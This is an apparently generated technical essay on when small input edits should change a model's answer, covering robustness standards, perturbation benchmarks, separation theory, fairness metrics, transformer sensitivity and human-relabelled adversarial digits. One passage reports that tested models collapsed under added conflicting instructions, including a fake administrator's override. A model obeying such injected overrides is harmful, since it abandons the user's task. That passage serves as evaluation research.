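# When small input perturbations should produce large output changes in machine learning evaluation

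## Why robustness tests assume that similar inputs deserve similar outputs

Robustness tests change a machine learning model's input slightly and check how the output responds. Most count any change in output as a fault, which is fair if the correct answer stayed the same. In law, medicine, chemistry and plenty of ordinary language, the correct answer often changes, and the size of the edit is a poor guide to whether it did.

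A question about a museum might read, "Entry is free for visitors under 18. Maya is 17. Does she pay?" The answer is no. Misspelling "visitors" as "visiters" doesn't change the answer, but changing Maya's age from 17 to 18 makes it yes. Each edit replaces one of the question's 62 characters.

A *perturbation*, or *edit*, is a small change that a tester makes to an input to see how a model's output changes. The *oracle* is whatever determines the correct answer for an input. In Maya's case it is the entry rule, and in other cases it may be a doctor's judgement, a laboratory measurement or a computation. An *answer-preserving edit* leaves the correct answer the same, and an *answer-changing edit* alters it. Which kind an edit is depends on the oracle, not on the size of the edit or the model's output. The same edit can therefore switch category when the rule changes. If the museum let in everyone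 under 21 for free, changing 17 to 18 would preserve the answer, as the typo does.

*Over-sensitivity* is a model's error of changing its output when the correct answer has not changed. *Over-invariance* (also called undersensitivity or excessive invariance) is the error of keeping the same output when the correct answer has changed.

| | Model's output stays the same | Model's output changes |
|---|---|---|
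| **Correct answer stays the same** (the typo) | Invariance, as it should be | Over-sensitivity |
| **Correct answer changes** (17 becomes 18) | Over-invariance | A change was due, but the new output must also be the new correct answer |

The table tracks change, which is only part of correctness, so a tester also needs to know whether the model's original answer was right. A model that gives the wrong answer, that Maya pays at 17, both with and without the typo is perfectly invariant. The bigger limitation is that a test built only from the top row cannot detect over-invariance, so a program that always prints "no" would pass every typo test for the museum question.

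### Where the assumption comes from

Robustness tests are based on the *continuity assumption* that inputs close together under some distance measure deserve the same or nearly the same output. The distance might be the number of changed characters or the sum of the differences in pixel brightness.

The assumption that similar inputs deserve similar outputs is appealing partly because machine learning relies on something like it. A learner has to use a finite number of labelled examples to predict labels for inputs it has never seen, which is impossible without some assumption about how the two relate. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs mostly share a label. The nearest-neighbour method relies on this directly by copying the label of the closest stored example. If labels varied arbitrarily from one input to the next, no number of examples would help. But a learner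 can do well on average if smoothness holds most of the time, whereas a robustness test applies it to particular pairs of inputs, some of which lie on opposite sides of a class boundary and should get different labels.

The assumption comes partly from research on adversarial examples in images. From 2013 on, researchers showed that they could make an image classifier change its label with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Human judgment determines the correct label in that setting, so an edit people cannot see cannot change it. Researchers therefore used a limit on pixel distance as a convenient substitute for asking people whether the correct label had changed. This substitute works poorly for text, where changing a 7 to an 8 alters only one character but is plainly visible to a reader.

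Answer-preserving edits are also practical because the edited inputs keep their original labels. Testers can therefore produce thousands of test cases without paying anyone to label them, and sometimes they need no labels at all. In a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) notes that metamorphic testing, which compares a system's outputs before and after a change to the input, works on unlabeled data. Each answer-changing edit, however, needs a new answer from the oracle.

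### Robustness and stability in technical standards

The broad definitions of robustness in current standards and guidance do not include the continuity assumption. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. The draft from ISO/IEC, the two international bodies that jointly publish computing standards, uses almost the same wording. Performance includes giving correct answers, so a model that still let Maya in free at 18 would fail both definitions.

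The assumption enters one level down, under the name of stability. EASA gives a formula for the stability of a model *f*:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Under this formula, if two inputs are less than δ apart, their outputs must be less than ε apart, where δ and ε are positive tolerances. The formula has no term for the correct answer. If 0 means free entry, 1 means paid entry, and ε is below 1, then no edit smaller than δ may change the decision, regardless of the admission rule.

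This requirement is right for the perturbations EASA mainly has in mind. Its example is sensor noise, and a flicker in an altitude reading does not move the aircraft. But the guidance also asks applicants to verify stability across the whole range of intended operating conditions, including "singular points, edge and corner cases". EASA's glossary definition of a singular point includes places where a mathematical function stops being well-behaved, and at some of these the correct output jumps. The guidance, which a later EASA project report dates to March 2024, is not binding. EASA has since begun formal rulemaking. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency opened a first proposal for three months of consultation and planned a second for 2026.

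The published international standard on proving robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is more careful. ISO/IEC (2023) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". A typical property to verify is that every rotation of a car image by up to 5 degrees still gets the label "car". Under the standard, engineers need prior information about the expected output before they demand stability, and the criterion suits a domain "where the expected answer is known to be similar". The standard advises against using stability properties on chaotic systems, except to compare one network with another. An engineer who copies only the definition will miss the condition that makes invariance a fair test.

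The published note on the companion term, sensitivity, apparently contains an editing error. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which is backwards. The final draft from ISO/IEC (2022) was correct and clearer. It said that stability means not responding when the input change is noise, and sensitivity means responding when the change is informative. Those two notes come close to the two rows of the table above.

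The 2025 draft, which covers statistical methods and is still open to change, puts more emphasis on invariance. It defines stability as an *ability* to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations", which makes stability read as a merit, whereas the 2023 text treated it as a measurable extent. ISO/IEC tells testers to consider what response they expect, and offers two main possibilities, that the output stays unchanged or that it changes within a given limit. Its worked examples come from a language-testing method named CheckList. In some, the output should stay the same after a tester swaps neighbouring characters or adds random web links to the end of social media posts. In another, a tester adds a positive phrase to a text, and a sentiment classifier's confidence in "positive" should rise, or at least not fall by much. The scheme has no obvious place for a small edit that *must*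 produce a large change.

### Two tests from 2026

Tests published in 2026 still assume that similar inputs deserve similar outputs. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) starts from 100 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A language model rewrites each problem using seven families of perturbation, at up to five levels of severity. The expected behaviour is "same answer" for six of the families: paraphrase, typing noise, reformatting, irrelevant sentences, extra padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task.

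Automatic gates then replace the oracle. One gate checks that the quantities the answer depends on are preserved. For most families, another language model checks that the new text still entails the old, and a judge model looks for changes of meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. An edit like Maya's birthday could not be included in the six families because it changes a number the answer depends on. The gates are sensible, though Golsefid leaves checking them against human annotators to future work.

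The main measure, also named Stability, is accuracy weighted by the size of the edit, so a correct answer counts for more when the problem was altered more heavily. The size score is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Both museum edits score 1/62, or about 0.016. The score does not measure changes in meaning, but this does no harm as long as the gates keep answer-changing edits out of the six families.

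The stronger models mostly passed. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash held up on all five families that altered wording, format or context. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, "collapsed" under irrelevant sentences and padding, meaning its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unedited problems. Microsoft's phi4-mini collapsed under typing noise. None of these was a leading model by the time the paper appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

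The performance of all four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's override. This is also the family of perturbations for which it is hardest to defend the claim that the problem itself requires the same answer. Arithmetic alone cannot determine whether a model should ignore the added text, so the tester had to choose a policy about whose instructions count, and made the reasonable choice that the model should stick to the original task.

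The seventh family, Knowledge Boundary, is the exception to this assumption because its edits make the question unanswerable, so the correct response becomes a refusal or a warning. Models flagged missing information 92 to 95% of the time. But o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini flagged impossible premises only 7 to 8% of the time, and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. The weakest model on ordinary problems, phi4-mini, flagged them 47% of the time. This looks a lot like over-invariance, since the models kept giving numerical answers when they should have refused or warned. The prompt may have contributed by telling models to return a final numerical answer, although the same prompt did not stop them from flagging missing information.

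Golsefid attributes the steepest fall in overall accuracy, at the top severity level, mainly to these impossible-premise questions. Much of the largest drop in a study of stability therefore came from edits that changed the correct response. However, no family of edits makes a *different number* correct.

The other study has a narrower design. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, paired 677 GSM8K problems with rewritten versions. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of numbers, so that "$5" became "5 dollars" or "60%" became "60 percent". They threw out any pair in which the rewrite introduced an ambiguity. A *flip* is a pair in which the model answers the original correctly and the variant incorrectly:

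flip(q, q′) = 1 if f(q) = a\* and f(q′) ≠ a\*, and 0 otherwise

The continuity assumption is visible in the notation, since one correct answer, a\*, serves for both problems.

| Model | All pairs flipped | Name swaps | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are startling for such trivial edits, but they should be read with care. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and a flip counts only movement from right to wrong. A model that gets borderline problems right or wrong largely by chance would also move from wrong to right on other pairs, so its overall accuracy might hardly change. The published figures rule out such a negligible change for one cell in the table. If 63.1% of all number-format pairs flipped, Mistral solved at least 63.1% of the originals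 and at most 36.9% of the variants, a loss of at least 26 points. The other rates are compatible with a smaller net loss, or with none.

Han and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal computations for the original and the variant drifted apart from layer to layer, and found that flipped pairs diverged earlier on average than stable ones. They then copied internal states from the run on the original problem into the run on the variant, a technique called activation patching. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 flipped cases for Llama, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They call it self-correction when the difference between the two runs shrinks again in later layers.

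All of this vocabulary depends on the edit preserving the answer. If the variant had been Maya at 18, copying in the internal states from Maya at 17 would push the model towards the wrong answer, and a difference that faded from layer to layer would mean that the model was losing the fact that changed the answer.

The edits in these tests, such as changing "$5" to "5 dollars" or consistently renaming a character, should leave the answer unchanged because they preserve every quantity and every relation between quantities. The original and the variant therefore have the same equation and must have the same answer. This has little to do with how close the two texts are. A heavy paraphrase can replace most of a problem's wording and still preserve the equation, while changing a single digit can alter it.

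Invariance cannot show that a model read the problem. A lookup table that stored the 677 original answers and returned the one for the most similar question could score zero flips. Exposing it would require edits that change the correct answer, such as those in the contrast sets that experts write around individual test items.

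## What theory says about when that assumption can hold

No classifier that uses two or more labels can be continuous everywhere. If a photograph that a classifier labels "cat" fades into one it labels "dog" in steps too small to see, the label has to switch at some step. Text has no in-between values, but it can change one character at a time. A few dozen of these edits can turn a question with the answer yes into one with the answer no, and somewhere on the way two strings one character apart get different labels. If EASA's stability formula applied to every pair of possible images, only yes-or-no classifiers that give every image the same label would satisfy it.

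The continuity assumption can therefore only be about inputs that actually occur. It means that the correct label stays constant within some distance of each one. Whether this is true depends on how far apart inputs with different correct labels are.

### How much room the classes need

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input distance that it shows anywhere:

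L = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / dist(x, x′), over all pairs x ≠ x′

A function with a Lipschitz constant of L = 2 can change by at most 2 for every unit of distance. A yes-or-no decision about images has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the output jumps by 1 at the decision boundary, however close together the images on either side are. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) illustrates this with two training points and a boundary halfway between them.

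Most classifiers avoid the problem by computing a continuous score for each label and picking the highest, so the Lipschitz condition can apply to the scores. Suppose each score has constant L and the top score leads by a margin m. An edit smaller than m/(2L) lowers the top score by less than m/2 and raises any other score by less than m/2, so the label cannot change. This guarantee takes little computation, whereas computing exactly how often a network withstands every small perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. For that reason, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) mostly uses classifiers with L = 1 and calculates a conservative estimate from the margins. The guarantee does not show whether the label *ought* to stay the same.

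In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a classifier can also be accurate. They call classes *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart. They proved that if classes are r-separated, some classifier labels every input correctly, even under any perturbation up to size r.

The proof is a recipe. Give each class *i* the score dist(x, class *i*)/r, and pick the class with the lowest score. An input's own class scores 0, because the input belongs to it, and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by at most r changes each score by at most 1. The right class therefore ends up at 1 or below and the others at 1 or above. (An exact tie at 1 is possible, so strictly the gap must be a hair wider than 2r or the edit a hair smaller than r.)

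Yang and colleagues also measured the gaps in four image datasets. They defined distance as the largest change to any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual limit on perturbations | Smallest gap between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
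| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Once Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, each gap is more than twice the limit, as the theorem requires. They concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from training methods and is not inherent in the task. Tsipras and colleagues had used an artificial distribution to argue that the trade-off is inherent. Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in that distribution overlap, which classes of real images in these datasets almost never do.

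A robust and accurate classifier may exist even if training doesn't find it. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, but none under attack. A network trained with a strong penalty on output changes near the training images got 84.5% right, and 48.6% under attack. It withstood about 91% of attacks on the training images, so it could represent a robust function, but its robustness did not fully generalise to new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also attributes the problem to poor generalisation, and stresses the amount of training data.

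More data doesn't help when the classes are too close together. If two images with different correct labels are less than 2r apart, the zones of radius r around them overlap, and any image in the overlap would need both labels. The classifier can still label both originals correctly, but it can't be robust out to r around both. If they are less than r apart, each original is inside the other's zone, so holding the label constant around one makes the other wrong. The museum question is like this, since a model whose answer never changes under a single-character edit must be wrong about Maya at either 17 or 18.

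The theorem is about whole classes, but the measurements cover only collected images. A gap of 0.737 between MNIST training images doesn't rule out a much closer image that a person would read as a different digit. Researchers have made such images and had people confirm the new labels.

### Why distance and the correct answer come apart

Those researchers were Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, who also gave the problem its clearest formal statement. They write O for the oracle, which gives each input its true label, or a "garbage" label ⊥ if the input makes no sense. Starting from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly, they define two kinds of adversarial example x\*, both within a distance ε of x:

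- A *sensitivity adversarial example* changes the classifier's output: f(x\*) ≠ f(x).
- An *invariance adversarial example* leaves the output alone, f(x\*) = f(x), although the true label has changed to another real label: O(x\*) ≠ O(x) and O(x\*) ≠ ⊥.

These are close to over-sensitivity and over-invariance, but the definition of a sensitivity example leaves out the oracle, so it assumes that no change within ε alters the true label. Where that assumption is false, a correct prediction can count as a sensitivity adversarial example. With ε set at one character, this happens when a model correctly starts charging Maya when she turns 18.

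The safe value of ε depends on the *smallest class-changing perturbation*, where y is the true label of x:

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

In the example of Maya at 17, the smallest edit that changes the correct answer is one character. For another question it can be far larger, so a limit on perturbation size that suits one input may be wrong for another.

Even choosing a separate limit for each input would leave a problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Counting changed characters isn't aligned, because a full paraphrase of the museum question is further from the original than the version with an 18-year-old is. If a tester sets ε below ε\*(x), a model can pass despite getting the paraphrase wrong. Setting ε above ε\*(x) is worse,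 because a model can then pass only by getting the 18-year-old version wrong.

Pixel distance has the same defect. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise that changed the original photograph by the same pixel distance, but the noise was imperceptible.

Building a fully aligned distance is provably as hard as solving the task itself, so looking for one doesn't make the problem easier. Someone with an aligned distance could store one labelled example from each class and give any new input the label of the nearest one. Because the distance is aligned, the nearest example always comes from the input's own class, so this classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if they get the same label and 1 otherwise.

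The lemma rules out a universal distance measure, but most testers don't need one. They only have to know that a particular kind of edit, such as changing "$5" to "5 dollars", preserves the answer. Alignment is also a much stronger condition than r-separation. Classes can be well separated while inputs within one class are scattered far apart. Invariance out to r is then safe, but the distance is still misaligned. Yang and colleagues' optimism is therefore compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' pessimism, because the former applies to small perturbation limits on datasets with wide gaps between classes, while the latter applies to any attempt to use one distance in place of the oracle.

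### A task in which the wrong classifier passes

A model that ignores meaningful changes ought to lose accuracy, yet over-invariant models can do well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain how with an artificial task. A fair coin sets a hidden value z to +1 or −1, and the input consists of several numbers that depend on it:

- x₁ is z/2, so it is +0.5 or −0.5. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
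- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- A further d numbers are mostly noise, with averages that lean towards z by only 1/√d.

The parameter k describes how messy the data are, and it is large for uncurated data. At k = 100, x₂ matches the true label 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But people who assemble datasets discard odd cases, which can strengthen accidental correlations. Tramèr and colleagues represent a cleaned dataset by k = 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the true label with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%.

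A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ gives the same output under noise of up to 0.99, because x₂ is +1 or −1. But noise above 0.5 can change the true label. If z is +1, subtracting 0.6 from x₁ takes it from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the correct answer to −1, while the classifier still outputs +1.

The table compares it with a classifier that reads x₁ and is therefore always right. An adversary picks the worst noise within the limit for each input. The figures leave out the small rate of labelling mistakes that the full model includes.

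| | Reads x₁ | Reads x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 95.5% |
| Noise up to 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Noise up to 0.99, scored against the original label | 0% | 95.5% |
| Noise up to 0.99, scored against the new true label | 100% | 0% |

A standard robustness test with a limit of 0.99 would reject the perfect classifier and approve the one that reads the wrong number, but with a limit of 0.4 it would rank them correctly.

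The cleaned data can also produce the opposite fault. The most accurate classifier on the recorded labels puts a little weight on each of the d noisy numbers. Shifting all of them together by an amount proportional to 1/√d, which is tiny when d is large, flips its output.

The task proves that an over-invariant classifier can score well, but it doesn't prove that training will produce one. Tramèr and colleagues point to a real counterpart of x₂. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and noise of 0.4 doesn't disturb it, though it isn't what defines an 8. They suggest scrambling the irrelevant features during training so that the model has to use x₁. This requires knowing which features are irrelevant, which again takes knowledge of the oracle.

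### Treating similar people similarly

A well-known definition of fairness imposes the same condition on decisions about people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that a decision procedure M satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. Here d measures how different the people are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how different their chances of each outcome are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1, and *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes individual fairness as a continuity requirement of which the Lipschitz version is a "rather strong" form.

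M assigns probabilities so that it can avoid the jump that every hard classifier must make. If eleven applicants are in a row, each 0.1 from the next, a fixed yes-or-no rule without a jump would have to treat them all alike, while a lottery can raise the chance of approval from 0 to 100% in ten equal steps. A lottery may suit an advertising network deciding which credit card to show someone, which is Dwork and colleagues' own example. It is less suitable for a museum with an age limit, where the decision should change abruptly at the cutoff.

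The condition alone is easy to satisfy, since a procedure that treats everyone identically always does. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the procedure with the smallest expected loss among those that meet the condition, and show that linear programming can find it.

Whether a rule counts as fair depends on d. If a fixed rule gives two people different outcomes, their chances differ by the maximum of 1, so the rule is fair only if d places them a full unit apart. To permit the museum's rule, d must put Maya at 17 and Maya at 18 at distance 1, though it could put two 17-year-olds with different names at distance 0. Such a metric already contains the entry rule. The same rule would be unfair under a metric that treats one birthday as a small difference.

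Dwork and colleagues describe the similarity metric as expressing "ground truth" or, failing that, society's best approximation to it. They say one of the most challenging parts of their framework is justifying the assumption that such a metric is available. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They also consider adjusting it deliberately, so that the strongest candidates from a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest from other groups. Such an adjustment changes which decisions the formula allows without changing the formula itself.

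Experts could judge the similarity of some pairs, but *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that judging only a sample of pairs can't guarantee fairness for all of them. The survey also describes an approach that compares a person with who they would have been if a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, had been different. This approach replaces closeness with a specific edit that somebody has judged irrelevant to the decision.

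### Counting the edits that change the answer

Distances can show whether an answer-changing edit is close by, but not how many such edits there are, which computer scientists measure with *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a string of bits is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) presents sensitivity as the counterpart of smoothness for discrete inputs.

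For three-bit strings, parity depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, so flipping any bit changes it. AND is 1 only for 111, so most single-bit flips leave it unchanged.

| Strings | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of AND |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 3 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 3 each | 1 each |
| 100, 010, 001, 000 | 3 each | 0 each |
| Average over all eight | 3 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Dividing by the three bits gives the share of single flips that change the answer, which is 100% for parity and 25% for AND. An invariance test built from random flips would mislabel every pair for parity and about a quarter of the pairs for AND. A low average also doesn't rule out highly sensitive inputs. For AND on ten bits, the average number of flips per string that change the answer falls to about 0.02, yet every flip changes the answer at the string of ten ones, which a tester sampling at random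 will rarely pick.

In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) extended the idea to language, where words constrain one another and swapping one at random often yields nonsense. They had a language model propose plausible replacements for a chosen block of words, and measured how much the correct label varied across the resulting texts. *Block sensitivity* is the largest total of this variation over all ways of dividing the text into non-overlapping blocks. The film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93, because replacing any one adjective leaves two others to keep it positive. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, because changing "funny" to "bleak" makes it negative, as does either of two other small changes.

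Across 15 language tasks, sentiment and similar classification tasks had low sensitivity. Tasks designed to require reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another, had the highest average sensitivity. Simple models did worse on more sensitive tasks. For a model that averages word representations, the correlation between a task's sensitivity and the model's improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71. RoBERTa, a large pretrained network, showed no such association across tasks, but within the sentiment task it was also less accurate on the more sensitive sentences.

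Hahn and colleagues could not have every altered sentence labeled by hand, so they used RoBERTa's labels in place of the oracle's. A high sensitivity score might therefore reflect RoBERTa's own over-sensitivity. To check, they had people label samples from one sentiment task and one implication task. Scores based on these labels correlated with the automatic ones at 0.85 and 0.91. The implication task remained clearly more sensitive, but its scores from human labels were lower than the automatic ones, so RoBERTa's mistakes may have inflated the automatic estimate.

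When someone reports a "sensitivity" figure, it matters whether the figure describes the task or the model. *SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how readily changing a word flips a given classifier's output, without trying the exponentially many combinations of words. In one example, a random user handle at the end of an airline complaint has an estimated sensitivity of 0.93 out of 1. The correct sentiment can't depend on that handle, so if the estimate is right, the classifier is over-sensitive to it.

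### Whether transformers can learn sensitive functions

Transformers, the network design behind current language models, are known to be bad at learning parity over long strings. For some years, researchers suspected that transformers couldn't represent it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts the history of the early impossibility proofs, which covered simplified transformers. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak hand-built a more realistic transformer that computes parity, but they found that ordinary training doesn't produce this solution.

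*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains that a transformer's attention steps average information over positions, so changing one bit in a string of n bits tends to shift the result by only about 1/n. For parity, that tiny shift has to reverse the output. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, can amplify the shift enough, but this depends on finely balanced weights, and a small random change to those weights usually destroys the effect.

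They measure this fragility as *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output after a small random nudge to all the weights. For outputs of +1 and −1, they prove that on very long inputs even tiny nudges give a sharpness of at least

(average sensitivity)/n − a term that shrinks as the network gets wider

For parity, the first term is n/n = 1, however long the string. A sharpness of 1 is as bad as if the nudge had replaced every answer with 0, halfway between the two labels. For a function that copies the first bit, the first term is 1/n, which shrinks toward 0 as the string gets longer. For majority vote, it shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√n. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits in a very narrow minimum in the space of possible weights, which is hard to find and easy to leave.

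Their experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and sharpness rose with length for parity but hardly at all for the other functions, where it was orders of magnitude lower. They also trained networks on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions and let them fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the real ones, meaning their outputs changed less often when the input changed. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had already reported a similar bias, and found that both transformers and older recurrent networks learn functions of increasing sensitivity as training goes on. But recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, learn parity easily, so the difficulty depends on the architecture.

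Transformers can do much the same by writing down intermediate results. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with this method, even at lengths of around 300.

Later work has mostly supported the explanation and narrowed what it covers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends it, arguing that functions which depend on many bits jointly should produce more sharply curved loss surfaces. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails at parity once strings are long enough, because almost every such network has some long string at which no single bit flip changes its output, and parity has no such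 string. But the same proof covers "sparse" parity, which depends on only a few fixed bits and which transformers learn easily at ordinary lengths, so random weights are evidently a poor guide to trained ones at the lengths people use. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which compared rival theories with experiments, found sparse parity easy on strings like those in training, as all the theories had predicted. For one failure it observed, it identifies sensitivity as the likeliest mechanism among the theories it tested, and locates the main barrier in learning and optimisation more than in what transformers can represent.

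None of this gives an error rate for a particular trained model. Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers encoders, which see the whole input at once, and functions with a single output, in the limit of very long inputs. Most current language models are decoders, which read from left to right, and many write out intermediate steps. The theorem also describes the loss landscape but doesn't determine where a given training run ends up.

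Transformers can be biased towards low sensitivity and still catch answer-changing edits. They learn to copy the first bit of an input well, even though flipping that bit always changes the output. They struggle when the output depends jointly on a great many positions, as parity does. The museum question is much closer to copying a bit than to parity, because its answer depends on two numbers and most other characters can change without affecting it. If a model still answers that Maya gets in free at 18, a general difficulty with sensitive functions is a poor explanation.

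## Altered images relabelled by people

When people's judgement determines an image's correct label, testers can show people an edited image to find out whether the edit changed the label. Testers can use this to directly check models trained or certified to withstand changes up to a certain size. They alter an image within that limit, ask people what they now see, and compare their answers with the model's.

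Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that a classifier can disregard much of an image. They built an invertible network, which can run backwards from output to input without losing information. Its output includes one number for each class, and only these determine the label. They combined the class numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. An approximate version of the attack also worked on ResNet-152, a standard network that isn't invertible.

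Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which does not reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the label. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training digits, but got 73.8% of test digits wrong without the pixel. Removing the pixel doesn't change the correct label, so the fault looks like over-sensitivity, although it arose because the network had not learned to use the digit's shape. They proposed a loss that also penalises class information in the unused numbers. In the invertible network, this loss cut the error without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

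Their image swaps could be any size, and no panel of people checked the results. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack with no size limit is trivial if only the final label matters. If a classifier mistakes one 3 for an 8, an attacker can replace any image of an 8 with that 3. They therefore kept their edits within the limits that robust models are meant to withstand. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that classifiers trained for this kind of robustness were more vulnerable to such edits than undefended ones.

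### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues worked with MNIST, whose images measure 28 by 28 pixels. Their first attack changes as few pixels as possible:

1. Take every training image with a different label, and make slightly rotated, shifted, slanted and resized copies. None of these changes should alter which digit it is.
2. Pick the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
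3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness scale, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the original, and use a generative model of digits to pick the most convincing result.

In one example, an 8 becomes a 3. The two images differ in three clusters of pixels. Each cluster can be changed or left as it was, which gives eight combinations, but only one cluster affects whether the digit is an 8 or a 3. Successful edits changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

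The second attack can change every pixel, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It aligns an image of another digit with the original in the same way, then blends the original towards it as far as the limit allows. Some target digits work better than others, so the attack always blends a 1 towards a 7 or a 4. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

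Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Edit | Limit | Edits that changed people's label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | As few pixels as possible | 55% |
| Every pixel, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
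| Every pixel, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Every pixel, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| Every pixel, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the automated search missed many possible edits at 0.4. For most of the hand-edited digits, the smallest class-changing perturbation was no larger than 0.4. These edits were deliberate, so the percentages don't estimate how often random noise of the same size would change a digit.

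Of the 100 few-pixel edits, the paper reports that 55 changed the label, 34 left it unchanged, and people didn't agree on 18. These counts add up to 107, so at least one of them must be wrong.

### Robust models that keep the old answer

Tramèr and colleagues next tested several models on the edits that had changed people's labels. Here they took the most common human answer as correct, a looser rule than 70% agreement. The table shows each model's results at a limit of 0.3 beside its score on a standard robustness test. Adversarial training, the defence in the last row, trains a model on deliberately perturbed images that keep their original labels.

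| Model | Correct under attack, scored against the original label | Agreement with people on edits that changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% |
| ABS, a published defence | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of it | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

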